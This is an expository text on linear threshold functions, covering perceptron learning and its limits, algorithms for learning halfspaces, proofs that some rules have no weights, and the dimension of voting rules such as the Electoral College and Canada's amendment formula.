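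If the learner also changes the weights after right answers, the second step of the proof fails, and the learning can fail too. Rosenblatt gives an example with two pictures. The first activates association units 1 and 3 and should get a yes, and the second activates units 2 and 3 and should get a no. Suppose the first picture appears ten times as often as the second, and each appearance adds 1 to the weights of the active units if the right answer is yes and subtracts 1 if it is no. After eleven pictures the weights are 10, -1 and 9. The second picture then scores -1 + 9 = 8, which gives a yes instead of a no, and its score keeps rising. Error correction gets both pictures right after two corrections.

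For an LTF whose 2^n inputs all appear equally often, adding y × xi to the i-th weight after every example gives weights proportional to the Chow parameters. For sgn(3x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5), one pass through the 32 inputs gives weights 28, 4, 4, 4 and 4, which wrongly make the first voter a dictator. Starting from these weights, the perceptron rule needs only three corrections to reach threshold -1 and weights 25, 7, 7, 7 and 7, which represent the function exactly.

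### Huge weights and linear programming

Each correction changes every weight by exactly 1. An LTF that needs a weight of size W therefore takes at least W corrections to learn exactly. For example, the rule that compares two 64-digit binary numbers needs a weight of 2^63, about 9.2 × 10^18. At a billion corrections per second, the perceptron would take at least 290 years to learn this rule.

Conversely, if integer weights of size at most W represent the rule without ties, the margin is at least 1/(W√(n + 1)), so by the convergence theorem the perceptron makes at most (n + 1)²W² mistakes. It therefore learns a family of rules with polynomially many mistakes exactly when polynomially large integer weights are enough for that family. By Håstad's theorem, the worst rules need integer weights that grow faster than exponentially in n.

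These figures apply if the learner has to get every possible input right. With a limited set of examples, the perceptron only has to fit those before it stops, which can be much easier. For 1,000 random pairs of 64-digit numbers, there is a 99.9% probability that the first 20 digits decide every comparison, in which case weights of up to 2^19 = 524,288 suffice.

Linear programming avoids the dependence on the size of the weights. Each example gives one linear inequality, y(a0x0 + ... + anxn) > 0, in the n + 1 unknown weights. The ellipsoid method, one way to solve such a system, starts with a ball of possible weightings and tests the one at its centre. If that weighting gets an example wrong, that example's inequality rules out half of the ball. The method then encloses the remaining half in an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, and tests its centre the same way.

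Each step reduces the ellipsoid's volume by a factor that depends only on n, so the number of steps grows with log(1/g) instead of 1/g². Fewer than two million steps are enough for comparing two 64-digit numbers. Each step takes more computation than a perceptron correction because the method has to update the ellipsoid's shape as well as its centre.

### How far the examples carry

Weights that fit the examples may still be wrong on new cases. A counting argument limits this risk if the examples and the new cases come from the same source at random. An LTF that errs on more than a fraction e of cases fits m random examples with probability at most (1 - e)^m. There are at most 2^(n²) LTFs, so the probability that any LTF with such a high error rate fits all the examples is below 2^(n²) × exp(-em). For 20 inputs and e = 1%, about 28,200 examples bring this below 1%, although there are more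 than a million possible combinations of input values. The argument doesn't depend on how the learner found the weights.

This is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which allows the learner a few errors in both directions. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) points out that Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper, usually credited with PAC learning, introduced a different model. Valiant's learner sees only examples whose answer is yes, but it can also choose inputs and request their answers. The rule it produces may miss a small fraction of the yes cases, but it must never output yes when the right answer is no.

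Hanneke and colleagues prove that LTFs on yes/no inputs are not learnable in Valiant's model with polynomially many examples and questions. With n inputs, the rule that always says yes is an LTF, and so is each of the 2^n rules that say no to just one combination of inputs. Even if every answer so far has been yes, any unchecked combination could be the one exception, so the learner can't safely accept it. With 40 inputs, a million checks cover fewer than one in a million combinations, and the learner would have to reject nearly all the rest, even if the correct answer is always yes. More computing power doesn't help, because the learner lacks information.

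Halfspaces become learnable if the learner may ask about any point in space, not just the corners of the cube. The points on the yes side of a hyperplane form a convex set, so if all three vertices of a triangle get a yes, so does everything inside. In two dimensions, the algorithm of Hanneke and colleagues takes the smallest convex polygon around the positive examples. For each vertex of the polygon, it extends the two sides that meet there and adds a third line to form a triangle around all the examples. At least one of these triangles lies entirely on the yes side, and the learner can confirm this by asking about its three vertices. This can't work with corners of the cube alone, because no corner lies inside a shape whose vertices are other corners. In PAC learning, a single wrong corner out of 2^n hardly matters, so the negative result comes from the ban on false positives.

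### When no weights fit

The convergence theorem doesn't cover examples that no LTF fits. For the rule "the two voters agree", the perceptron starts with all weights at zero and correctly classifies the first example, two yes votes. If it goes through the inputs in the same order as for AND, the next four examples produce the following weights.

| x1, x2 | Correct answer | Score | a0, a1, a2 afterwards |
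|---|---|---|---|
| +1, -1 | -1 | 0 | -1, -1, 1 |
| -1, +1 | -1 | 1 | -2, 0, 0 |
| -1, -1 | +1 | -2 | -1, -1, -1 |
| +1, +1 | +1 | -3 | 0, 0, 0 |

All four answers are wrong and the weights return to zero, so the same four errors repeat forever. AND, by contrast, gives the right answer on three of the four inputs.

Bradley Efron proved that the weights stay within fixed limits for any finite set of examples, even if no LTF fits them. Since the weights are whole numbers, they must eventually repeat if the examples come in a fixed cycle. You can't tell from a long run of corrections whether the weights are repeating or the learner needs more time, but a linear programme can prove that no weights fit the examples. A simple remedy is Gallant's "pocket" algorithm, which keeps the best weights found so far, though it isn't guaranteed to find good ones within a given number of steps.

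Finding the LTF with the fewest errors on a given list of examples is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve a huge class of other problems that have no known fast method. The problem can be difficult even when each of the 2^n inputs is equally likely. For that case, Kalai, Klivans, Mansour and Servedio gave an algorithm in 2008 that achieves error opt + e, where opt is the fraction of examples on which the best LTF errs. Its running time is about n^(1/e²), so for e = 0.1 the exponent is on the order of 100.

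*A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* cites strong evidence that this can't be improved much. Even a slightly smaller power of 1/e in the exponent would give faster algorithms for learning parity with noise. In that problem, the learner has to find an unknown subset of the inputs from examples where the correct answer is the product of that subset, but some of the given answers are wrong.

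### Settling for a weaker guarantee

Faster algorithms exist if the learner accepts an error that is larger than opt but shrinks as opt does. In the table, c is a positive constant that can differ from row to row, and other constant factors are omitted.

| Algorithm | Error | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues, 2008 | opt + e | n^(1/e²) |
| O'Donnell and Servedio, 2008 | opt^c + e | polynomial in n, exponential in a power of 1/e |
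| De and colleagues | 2^(-c(log(1/opt))^(1/3)) + e | polynomial in n, times 2^(log³(1/e)) |
| *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm*, 2025 | opt^c + e | polynomial in n and 1/e |

The algorithm in the last row, from November 2025, is the first for this problem whose running time is polynomial in both n and 1/e. Earlier polynomial-time methods worked for continuous inputs, such as those with a bell-shaped distribution, because few such inputs lie close to any given hyperplane. But many yes/no inputs can lie exactly on a hyperplane. For example, the score x1 + x2 is zero on half of the cube's corners. De and colleagues had also proved that no method that only matches Chow parameters can achieve an error of opt^c.

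The new algorithm first identifies the inputs with the largest weights. By the critical index lemma, the rule is then close to one of two types, so the algorithm tries both and checks which one worked. In the first type, a few inputs decide almost everything, and a linear programme finds their weights. In the second, the remaining weights are all of similar size, and their combined contribution behaves like random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. The algorithm uses this to estimate the few large weights and then fits the small ones. Estimating the large weights takes so few examples that probably none of them are mislabelled.

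The guarantee also holds if an adversary replaces a small fraction of the examples, inputs as well as answers, but it is very weak in practice. The proof gives c = 1/25, though it may be possible to improve the constant. Even ignoring the hidden constant factor, if the best LTF errs on 1% of examples, the error bound opt^(1/25) is 83%, which is worse than random guessing. Guaranteeing an error of 10% would require opt to be at most 10^(-25). The result matters for theory because the guarantee doesn't get worse as the number of inputs grows. Drawing a sample, hoping it contains no wrong answers and solving a linear programme doesn't have this property, since more inputs require a larger sample, which is less likely to be free of wrong answers.

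### Learning many threshold rules at once

When no single LTF fits the examples, a network of LTFs may. The perceptron rule doesn't directly apply to such a network, because the examples give the correct answers only for the final outputs, not for the units in between. The usual solution is to replace the sign function with a smooth one and adjust all the weights by gradient descent, which changes them in small steps that reduce the total error.

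In *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, Elser and Lal (2026) keep the sign function and treat learning as a search for values that satisfy two sets of constraints. Every training example gets its own copy of the network, including the weights. The first set requires each unit in each copy to obey its threshold rule with a prescribed margin. The second requires all copies to have the same weights, and each unit's output to equal the inputs it supplies to the next layer. The closest values that satisfy either set alone are easy to calculate. The algorithm repeatedly calculates both and moves the current values by a multiple of the difference between them. When the difference reaches zero, the network fits all the examples.

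Requiring a minimum margin limits how many inputs a unit can use. Elser and Lal scale the weights of a unit with m inputs so that their squares sum to m, and require an absolute score of at least √(m/s) for a chosen number s. If k inputs matter to a rule, its margin is at most 1/√k, which becomes √(m/k) under this scaling, so k is at most s. With s = 3, a unit can only copy an input, reverse it, or take the majority of three inputs, some of them possibly reversed. If one of the three is a constant, the majority becomes AND or OR. The limit on k assumes that the training examples include every combination of the inputs that matter to the unit.

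Elser and Lal tested the method on two random logic circuits with 32 inputs, 32 outputs and five layers. One consisted of AND and OR gates and the other of three-input majority gates. With 256 of the more than four billion possible inputs as training examples, accuracy on new inputs was approaching 100% when the test ended after a million steps. With 128 examples, accuracy stayed well below 100%. Elser and Lal estimate that slightly more than 128 examples contain enough information to determine the circuit. A standard network trained by gradient descent on the same data did not approach 100% accuracy, even with 512 examples.

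Part of this advantage comes from the set-up, because the network had as many layers as the circuits and s = 3 restricted it to the kinds of gates they contained. The standard network had no such restriction. The convergence theorem has no direct equivalent here. With convex constraints the difference would shrink at every step, but the threshold constraints are not convex, so it can grow again.

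## How to prove that a rule has no weights

A perceptron that keeps making mistakes may just need more training, so its failure never proves that a rule has no weights. A proof has to rule out infinitely many weightings, and adding up the scores of a few inputs is often enough to do that.

### Exclusive or

The exclusive or (XOR) of two inputs is yes when exactly one of them is yes. A staircase light with a switch at each end follows this rule, because flipping either switch always changes the light. If XOR had weights, its four scores would need these signs:

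| x1, x2 | Correct answer | Score | Required sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, -1 | yes | a0 + a1 - a2 | zero or positive |
| -1, +1 | yes | a0 - a1 + a2 | zero or positive |
| +1, +1 | no | a0 + a1 + a2 | negative |
| -1, -1 | no | a0 - a1 - a2 | negative |

The two yes scores for XOR add up to 2a0, so 2a0 cannot be negative. The two no scores also add up to 2a0, so 2a0 must be negative. Both cannot be true, so XOR has no weights. The agreement rule reverses all four required signs, which leads to the same contradiction, so it has no weights either.

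A rule has no weights if fixing some of its inputs leaves XOR. Fixed inputs of an LTF only add a constant to the score, so the rule for the remaining inputs is still an LTF. For example, parity answers yes when the number of yes inputs is odd. Fixing all but two of its inputs leaves XOR or the agreement rule, neither of which has weights, so parity with two or more inputs has no weights.

### Two quick checks

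In an LTF, the sign of an input's weight fixes the direction in which the input pushes, so changing the input from -1 to +1 cannot turn a no into a yes in one situation and a yes into a no in another. According to *Joint Realizability of Monotone Boolean functions* (2020), Paull showed that threshold functions must have this property. XOR lacks it, and so does the rule "exactly two of the three judges say yes", in which the third judge's yes can help or hurt. If a rule has the property, we can reword every input that pushes towards no, as with the lender's question about defaults, to get a simple game.

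Another check compares voters. Voter i is at least as useful as voter j if i can replace j in any winning coalition that contains j but not i, and the coalition still wins. John Isbell introduced this comparison in the 1950s. In a weighted rule, the heavier of two voters is always at least as useful as the lighter one, so a rule has no weights if it has two voters and neither is at least as useful as the other. Voting theorists call a game complete if any two voters can be compared in this way. *Sequential testing problem* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate a rule by checking its inputs one at a time, uses the term "regular".

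The rule "(1 and 2) or (3 and 4)" passes the check on direction, because an extra yes never turns a win into a loss, but it fails the comparison of voters. Voter 1 would need more weight than voter 3, since {1, 2} wins and {2, 3} loses, but voter 3 would also need more weight than voter 1, since {3, 4} wins and {1, 4} loses. The rule therefore has no weights.

Swapping members between coalitions gives the same result. If the winning coalitions {1, 2} and {3, 4} exchange voters 2 and 3, they become {1, 3} and {2, 4}, which both lose. With a quota q, the two winning coalitions would together weigh at least 2q and the two losing ones less than 2q, but both pairs contain the same four voters and so must have the same total weight.

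*Characterization of threshold functions* (Freixas, Freixas and Kurz, 2016) gives the example of a family choosing a weekend plan. Ann and Bob have two children, Claire and Dylan, and a plan needs the consent of at least one parent and at least one child. Ann and Claire can approve a plan together, and so can Bob and Dylan. If the four regroup as parents and children, neither pair can. A plan fails exactly when both parents or both children object, so the rule for blocking a plan is "(1 and 2) or (3 and 4)".

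For small groups, these checks are enough to decide whether a rule has weights. Every simple game with at most three voters has weights. Slinko attributes this result to Shapley in *Simple Games beyond Weighted Majority Games*. Freixas and colleagues report that the smallest complete games without weights have six voters.

One such game is a committee of two directors and four staff members, in which a motion needs three yes votes, at least one of them from a director. An extra yes vote never defeats a motion. The directors are equally useful, as are the staff members, and a director is more useful than a staff member. Yet two winning coalitions, each with one director and two staff members, can regroup into the two directors, who have too few votes, and the four staff members, who have no director. No weights can make both original coalitions win and both new ones lose.

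### The complete test

All these proofs use the same device, a list of yes inputs and an equally long list of no inputs with the same sum. Here we add inputs position by position, as vectors. The XOR inputs (+1, -1) and (-1, +1) add up to (0, 0), and so do (+1, +1) and (-1, -1). The device is general enough to catch every rule without weights:

A rule is a linear threshold function if and only if, for every k, no list of k yes inputs has the same sum as a list of k no inputs.

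The lists may repeat inputs. *A complete classification of equational classes of threshold functions included in clones* (Couceiro, Lehtonen and Schölzel, 2013) states the theorem for all Boolean functions, including those in which an extra yes among the inputs can change the output from yes to no. A rule is k-asummable if no such pair of lists of length k or less exists, and asummable if none exists at any length.

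One half of the proof repeats the argument for XOR. Suppose a rule has weights, and a list of k yes inputs has the same sum as a list of k no inputs. The scores in a list add up to ka0 plus a weighted sum of the list's totals in each position, so both lists have the same total score. But every yes input has a score of at least zero and every no input has a negative score, so the two totals cannot be equal, which is a contradiction.

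The other half of the proof is to find weights whenever no such lists exist. A rule that always gives the same answer has weights, so suppose both answers occur. Let Y be the smallest convex set containing all the yes corners of the cube, and N the smallest one containing all the no corners. Every point of Y is an average of yes corners, in proportions that add up to 1, and every point of N is such an average of no corners.

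Suppose first that Y and N do not meet. Choose p in Y and q in N as close together as possible, and use p - q as the weight vector. Every yes corner then has a weighted sum at least as large as that of p, because otherwise moving slightly from p towards that corner would bring us closer to q. Similarly, every no corner has a weighted sum at most as large as that of q. The weighted sum of p exceeds that of q by the square of the distance between them, so a threshold halfway between the two sums gives the right answer at every corner.

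Now suppose that Y and N share a point. That point is a weighted average of yes corners and also of no corners. The proportions in these averages satisfy linear equations with whole-number coefficients. If such equations have a non-negative solution, they have one in fractions, so we can take the proportions to be fractions with a common denominator k. If we list each corner with proportion p exactly kp times, we get k yes inputs and k no inputs with the same sum, which the assumption rules out.

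For XOR, Y and N are the two diagonals of a square, which cross at its centre. For "(1 and 2) or (3 and 4)", Y and N also meet at the centre of the cube.

Kawana and Matsui (2021), in *Trading Transforms of Non-weighted Simple Games*, credit the theorem to Elgot and Chow, who both published on it in 1961, and to Muroga's later work on linear inequalities. Alan Taylor and William Zwicker found it independently in 1992, in terms of voting. Each input is then a coalition of voters, and two lists of coalitions have the same sum exactly when every voter appears equally often in both. Coalitions can exchange members to turn one such list into the other, which Taylor and Zwicker call a trading transform. A simple game is trade robust if no such exchange turns a list of winning coalitions into a list of losing ones, and by the theorem a simple game is weighted exactly when it is trade robust. *Probabilistically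 stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) points out that the same kind of separation argument is standard in comparative probability, the study of when a ranking of events by likelihood can come from numerical probabilities.

### When lists of length two are not enough

Gvozdeva and Slinko (2018) note in *Weighted and Roughly Weighted Simple Games* that lists of length two are enough to identify most games without weights. Einy and Haimanko (2026) show in *Large player classes and approximately weighted voting* that a game passes the test for length two exactly when any two coalitions are comparable, meaning that one of them can replace the other alongside any group of outsiders without turning a win into a loss. This condition is a stronger version of the comparison between voters.

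A game can pass this stronger check and still have no weights. Gabelman found an example with nine voters arranged in a three-by-three square. Each voter has a weight, every row and column has the same total weight, and no other coalition has that total. The following weights have these properties.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 01001 | 10010 | 00100 |
| Row 2 | 10100 | 00001 | 01010 |
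| Row 3 | 00010 | 01100 | 10001 |

Every row and column adds up to 11,111. Each decimal place contains only three 1s in the whole square, so adding entries never produces a carry. A coalition therefore weighs 11,111 only if it has exactly one 1 in each place, which is true only of the three rows and the three columns.

In Gabelman's game, coalitions that weigh more than 11,111 win and those that weigh less lose. At exactly 11,111, rows win and columns lose. The three rows together contain each of the nine voters once, as do the three columns, so the rows can trade members and become the columns. Therefore no weights, including those in the table, can represent the game.

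No list of fewer than three coalitions proves this. The winning coalitions in a list each weigh at least 11,111 and the losing ones at most 11,111, so two lists with the same members can contain only coalitions that weigh exactly 11,111, which are the rows and columns. Each voter must appear in the same number of rows as columns, so every row and every column must appear equally often.

Taylor and Zwicker extended the construction to larger squares. With (m + 1)² voters, the game passes the test for every length up to m and fails it at m + 1. So no fixed maximum length is enough for all numbers of voters. Couceiro and colleagues describe Hellerstein's broader result that no finite set of conditions of this general type characterises the LTFs, and they show that this remains true even for simple games in which reversing every vote reverses the outcome.

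Gvozdeva and Slinko found a game with nine voters whose shortest lists have length four. Voters 1 to 5 have weights 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10, and voters 6 to 9 have weights 106, 105, 100 and 101. Coalitions heavier than 112 win and lighter ones lose. Exactly eight coalitions weigh 112.

| Winning at 112 | Losing at 112 |
|---|---|
| 4, 6 | 1, 3, 6 |
| 2, 3, 7 | 1, 4, 7 |
| 1, 3, 4, 8 | 2, 5, 8 |
| 1, 5, 9 | 3, 4, 9 |

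Each row of the table has its own heavy voter, who appears in no other row, so two lists with the same members must use a row's winning and losing coalitions equally often. The light voters in a row's two coalitions differ. In the first row, for instance, the winning coalition has voter 4 where the losing coalition has voters 1 and 3. These differences cancel only if the lists use all four rows. Peter Fishburn had found suitable weights for any number of light voters from five up, and Gvozdeva and Slinko use them to build games that need longer and longer lists.

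### How long the lists can be

For a given number of voters n, we only need to check proofs up to a certain length. The proportions in a proof satisfy n + 2 equations: one for each voter, one that makes the two totals equal, and one that sets both totals to 1. If these equations have a non-negative solution, they have one with at most n + 2 nonzero proportions. So a proof never needs more than n + 2 different inputs, though it may have to repeat some many times.

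Cramer's rule, which also bounded the size of whole-number weights, then gives the proportions as fractions whose common denominator is a determinant. Multiplying them by this determinant gives lists whose length is the determinant. Kawana and Matsui prove that lists no longer than the largest determinant of any matrix with n + 1 rows and columns and entries 0 and 1 are enough. This determinant is at most (n + 2)^((n+2)/2) / 2^(n+1) by Hadamard's inequality. Gvozdeva and Slinko had earlier proved a bound of (n + 1)n^(n/2), and Taylor and Zwicker's original bound was 2^(2^n).

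| Voters | Some game needs at least | Kawana and Matsui | Gvozdeva and Slinko | Taylor and Zwicker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 32 | 1,512 | about 1.8 × 10^19 |
| 9 | 4 | 320 | 196,830 | about 1.3 × 10^154 |
| 10 | 4 | 1,458 | 1,100,000 | about 1.8 × 10^308 |

The lower bound in the table is (n - 1)/2, rounded down. It grows in proportion to n, while the best known upper bound grows faster than exponentially, so the worst case could be far shorter than that bound.

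Games with few kinds of voters are easier to test. Freixas and colleagues show that a complete game with only two kinds of voters either has weights or fails the test at length two. The committee of directors and staff is such a game.

With more kinds of voters, a game that passes the test for length two may have no weights, but it comes close to having them if each kind has many members. Einy and Haimanko scale the weights to add up to 1 and show that, with d kinds of voters and at least m of each, some weighting lets no losing coalition outweigh a winning one by more than (log d + 2)/m. With four kinds of voters and at least 100 of each, that limit is 4% of the total weight. For a fixed d, the share of coalitions that the best weighting misclassifies also shrinks towards zero as m grows, at least as fast as a constant times 1/√m.

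### Letting a linear programme decide

A linear programme finds either the weights or the lists, so we needn't search by hand. The unknowns are the weights and the quota q. Every winning coalition must weigh at least q, and every losing one at most q - 1. Requiring a gap of 1 excludes no weighted rule, since we can scale up the weights and quota until the gap is that large.

If the programme finds a solution, we have the weights. If it has none, then by Farkas' lemma there are non-negative multipliers, one per coalition, that combine the inequalities into a contradiction. These multipliers are the proportions from the proof above. For "(1 and 2) or (3 and 4)", they are 1/2 for each of {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {1, 3} and {2, 4}. For Gabelman's game, they are 1/3 for each row and each column. Anyone can check either result without trusting the software, by testing the weights on the coalitions or by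 counting how often each voter appears in the two lists.

The programme has one inequality for each of the 2^n coalitions, which is about a million for 20 voters and a billion for 30. In a simple game, only the minimal winning and maximal losing coalitions need inequalities. For the committee of directors and staff, these are 16 winning and 10 losing coalitions out of 64.

This shortcut does not always keep the programme small, because a rule with few minimal winning coalitions can have very many maximal losing ones. Suppose 40 voters form 20 pairs, and a motion passes if both members of at least one pair vote for it. There are only 20 minimal winning coalitions, but a maximal losing coalition contains exactly one member of each pair, so there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 of them.

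Peled and Simeone avoided this problem in 1985 with an algorithm that starts from the minimal winning coalitions and takes time polynomial in the length of that list and the number of voters. It first checks whether all voters are comparable. The game with 20 pairs fails this check, so the algorithm never lists its losing coalitions. If the voters are comparable, there are few enough maximal losing coalitions for the algorithm to list them and solve the linear programme.

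The task is much harder if we have only a logical formula for the rule. Given any formula F and two new inputs, we can build the rule "F is true and exactly one of the two new inputs is yes". If F is never true, this rule always answers no, so it is an LTF. If some combination of inputs makes F true, fixing those inputs leaves XOR, so the rule has no weights. A polynomial-time method for recognising LTFs from formulas would therefore also solve the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether a formula can ever be true. No polynomial-time method is known for that problem.

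### Averaging over symmetry

Many rules treat some of their voters alike, which can shorten a proof to a line or two. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made symmetry a general tool in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. If permuting a rule's voters in a certain way leaves the rule unchanged, then permuting its weights in the same way gives another weighting of the same rule. The average of the two weightings also works, because the average of two negative scores is negative and the average of two scores of at least zero is at least zero. If we average over all the permutations that leave the rule unchanged, two voters get the same weight whenever one of these permutations moves one to the other's place.

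To prove that a rule has no weights, it is enough to exclude weightings that share its symmetry. The rule "(1 and 2) or (3 and 4)" stays the same if we swap the members of a pair or swap the two pairs. These swaps can move any voter to any other's place, so if the rule had weights, it would also have equal weights for all four voters. But equal weights would give {1, 2} and {1, 3} the same total, and {1, 2} wins while {1, 3} loses, so the rule has no weights.

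If a rule that treats all voters alike has weights, it also has equal weights. The score is then a linear function of the number of yes votes, so it changes sign at most once as that number rises from 0 to n. The rule is therefore an LTF exactly when its output changes at most once. XOR gives no, yes, no for zero, one and two yes votes, so it has no weights. Parity on more than two voters has none either, because its output changes with each additional yes vote.

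In the committee, averaging reduces the six weights to two, D for a director and S for a staff member. Coalitions with the same numbers of directors and staff members now give the same inequality, which leaves 3 × 5 = 15 cases instead of 64. Three of them are enough for a proof. One director and two staff members win, so D + 2S ≥ q. Two directors lose, so 2D < q, and four staff members lose, so 4S < q. Adding the last two inequalities and halving the result gives D + 2S < q, which contradicts the first.

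Symmetry can also help show that a rule has no weights. Suppose seven voters, numbered 1 to 7, sit in a circle, and a coalition wins if it contains some voter and the voters one and three places further on. The smallest winning coalitions are {1, 2, 4}, {2, 3, 5} and so on around the circle. Rotating the circle leaves the rule unchanged, so only equal weights need checking. They fail because they give {1, 2, 4} and {1, 2, 3} the same total, but only {1, 2, 4} wins.

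Gvozdeva and Slinko call a game roughly weighted if it has non-negative weights, not all zero, that classify every coalition correctly except possibly those that weigh exactly the quota. Gabelman's game is roughly weighted, with the weights in its square, but the circle of seven is not. Averaging would turn any rough weights for the circle into equal ones, and the losing coalition {3, 5, 6, 7} would then outweigh the winning coalition {1, 2, 4} by four to three. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already noted in 1944 that some games with seven players lack weights in a much stronger sense than those with six.

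Averaging helps only if the rule has symmetry. Einy and Haimanko point out that no two voters are interchangeable in the nine-voter game derived from a magic square. Averaging therefore doesn't help there, and the proof has to use the lists of rows and columns.

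## Voting rules that no single set of weights reproduces

Governments and parliaments use some voting rules that no single set of weights can reproduce. The proof is often a single trade, in which two winning coalitions exchange members and both become losing. The simplest such rule is a two-stage election.

### A majority of majorities

Three states, A, B and C, have three voters each. A motion carries a state if at least two of its voters say yes, and passes if it carries at least two states. Voters a1, a2, b1 and b2 can pass a motion together, and so can a1, a3, b1 and b3. Suppose the first coalition gives b2 to the second and receives a3 in return.

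| Coalition | Votes in A | Votes in B | States carried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1, a2, b1, b2 | 2 | 2 | A and B | wins |
| a1, a3, b1, b3 | 2 | 2 | A and B | wins |
| a1, a2, a3, b1 | 3 | 1 | A | loses |
| a1, b1, b2, b3 | 1 | 3 | B | loses |

Together, the two winning coalitions include a1 and b1 twice each and a2, a3, b2 and b3 once each. The two losing coalitions include the same voters the same number of times, so any set of weights gives both pairs the same total. But a set of weights that reproduced the rule would have to give the winning pair a larger total, so no such set exists.

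Symmetry gives another proof. The rule stays the same if two voters in a state swap places, or if two whole states do, so if any weights reproduced it, equal weights for all nine voters would too. But four votes can win and five can lose, as in the example of nine voters with three shared sources. The gap widens as the states grow. With 101 voters in each of three states, 102 of the 303 votes can be enough to win, and 201 can be too few.

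The United States elects its president in a similar way. Each state has a number of electors, and nearly every state gives all of them to the candidate with the most votes there. Maine and Nebraska choose some of theirs by district. A candidate needs 270 of the 538 electors to win. *One Person, One Vote?*, a textbook chapter on yes/no voting, describes the Electoral College as a type of weighted voting system. That is true if the voters are the states, weighted by their electors, but not if the voters are the citizens.

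Suppose there are only two candidates, and two coalitions of citizens each carry California, with 54 electors, Texas, with 40, and some other states with 200 between them. Each coalition has 294 electors and wins California and Texas by a single vote, but with different voters. Now the first coalition gives the second a Texan in exchange for a Californian. The first loses Texas and drops to 254 electors, and the second loses California and drops to 240. Both fall short of the 270 needed to win.

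In the 2000 and 2016 US presidential elections, the winner had fewer votes nationwide than the main opponent. Those results rule out equal weights for all citizens but not heavier weights for voters in some states, whereas the exchange rules out every set of weights.

### One senator for one representative

A federal bill in the United States becomes law if majorities of the House of Representatives and the Senate pass it and the president signs it. The House has 435 members and the Senate 100, and the vice president breaks ties in the Senate. Without the president's signature, two thirds of each chamber can still enact the bill, which takes 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

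Two coalitions that each consist of the president, 218 representatives and 51 senators can each enact a law. If the first gives the second a senator it lacks and receives a representative in return, the first has 219 representatives but only 50 senators, and the second has 52 senators but only 217 representatives. Neither can now enact a law, because each has lost its majority in one chamber and neither has two thirds of both. Therefore no set of weights reproduces the rule. The same exchange works in an exercise in *One Person, One Vote?* about an invented federation with four senators and five representatives.

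Two weighted rules together do reproduce the American procedure, if a bill has to pass both.

- The House rule gives each representative weight 1 and the president 72, with a quota of 290. With the president's support, 218 representatives are enough, and without it the bill needs 290.
- The Senate rule gives each senator weight 2, the vice president 1 and the president 33, with a quota of 134. The president and 51 senators have 135. The president, the vice president and 50 senators have exactly 134, while the president and 50 senators alone have 133. Without the president, 67 senators reach 134, but 66 senators and the vice president have only 133.

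The president's veto does not require a third rule, because the president can have a weight in both existing rules. The UN Security Council needs only one weighted rule, since a large enough weight for the permanent members captures both the veto and the nine-vote requirement.

### When one-for-one exchanges are not enough

Most amendments to Canada's constitution need the approval of at least seven of the ten provinces, which together must have at least half the population. (Parliament must also agree, but voting theorists leave this out of the calculation.) Swapping one province for another between two winning coalitions cannot show that this rule has no weights, because the coalition that receives the larger province gains population and keeps the same number of provinces, so it still wins.

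Trading two provinces for one works better. According to *One Person, One Vote?*, Ontario had 38.3% of the population in the 2016 census, Quebec 23.2%, British Columbia 13.2%, Alberta 11.6%, Manitoba 3.6% and Saskatchewan 3.1%. The four Atlantic provinces (Nova Scotia, New Brunswick, Newfoundland and Labrador, and Prince Edward Island) together had 6.6%.

| Coalition | Provinces | Population | Result |
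|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario, Manitoba, Saskatchewan, Atlantic four | 7 | 51.6% | wins |
| Quebec, Alberta, British Columbia, Atlantic four | 7 | 54.6% | wins |
| Ontario, Quebec, Atlantic four | 6 | 68.1% | loses |
| The four western provinces, Atlantic four | 8 | 38.1% | loses |

After the first coalition trades Manitoba and Saskatchewan to the second for Quebec, the first has too few provinces and the second has too few people. So no weights reproduce this rule either, even though any two provinces are comparable, in that the more populous one is always at least as useful. Like the American rule, it combines two weighted rules, one that counts provinces and one that counts people.

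### Counting the weighted rules

The dimension of a voting rule is the smallest number of weighted rules that can be combined so that a motion passes under the voting rule exactly when it passes under all of them. Weighted rules have dimension 1, and the American and Canadian rules have dimension 2. Alan Taylor and William Zwicker introduced the concept in 1993.

Every simple game has a dimension. For each maximal losing coalition, we can write a weighted rule that gives its members weight 0 and everyone else weight 1, with a quota of 1. This rule rejects a motion exactly when all the motion's supporters belong to that coalition. A motion therefore passes all these rules exactly when its supporters form a winning coalition, so the dimension is at most the number of maximal losing coalitions.

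Trades between losing coalitions give lower bounds on a rule's dimension. Two losing coalitions are incompatible if no single weighted rule can reject both while accepting every winning coalition. This happens whenever they can exchange members so that both win, because the exchange leaves their combined weight unchanged. Kurz and Napel (2015), in *Dimension of the Lisbon Voting Rules in the EU Council*, point out that if a rule has k losing coalitions, any two of which are incompatible, its dimension is at least k, since each needs its own weighted rule to reject it.

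For the election with nine voters, the two kinds of bound meet. Its maximal losing coalitions consist of all three voters of one state and one voter from each of the others, which gives 27. For each state, choose three of these, so that no voter from the other two states appears twice. For state A, they could be A with b1 and c1, A with b2 and c2, and A with b3 and c3. The nine chosen coalitions are pairwise incompatible:

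- If two of them contain the same whole state, they can regroup. For example, A with b1 and c1 and A with b2 and c2 become A with b1 and b2 and A with c1 and c2, which both win.
- If one contains all of A and the other all of B, they have four votes in each of these states between them. They can share these out two and two, so that both carry A and B.

The dimension is therefore at least 9, and nine weighted rules are enough. One of them gives weight 0 to b1 and to every voter in A, weight 2 to b2 and b3, and weight 1 to every voter in C, with a quota of 2. Every winning coalition reaches the quota, because it has two votes in C or a vote from b2 or b3. The coalition of A, b1 and any one voter in C has weight 1, so it loses. Putting b2 or b3 in the place of b1 gives two more such rules, and doing the same with each of the other states in the place of A brings the total to nine. Together they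 reject all 27 maximal losing coalitions.

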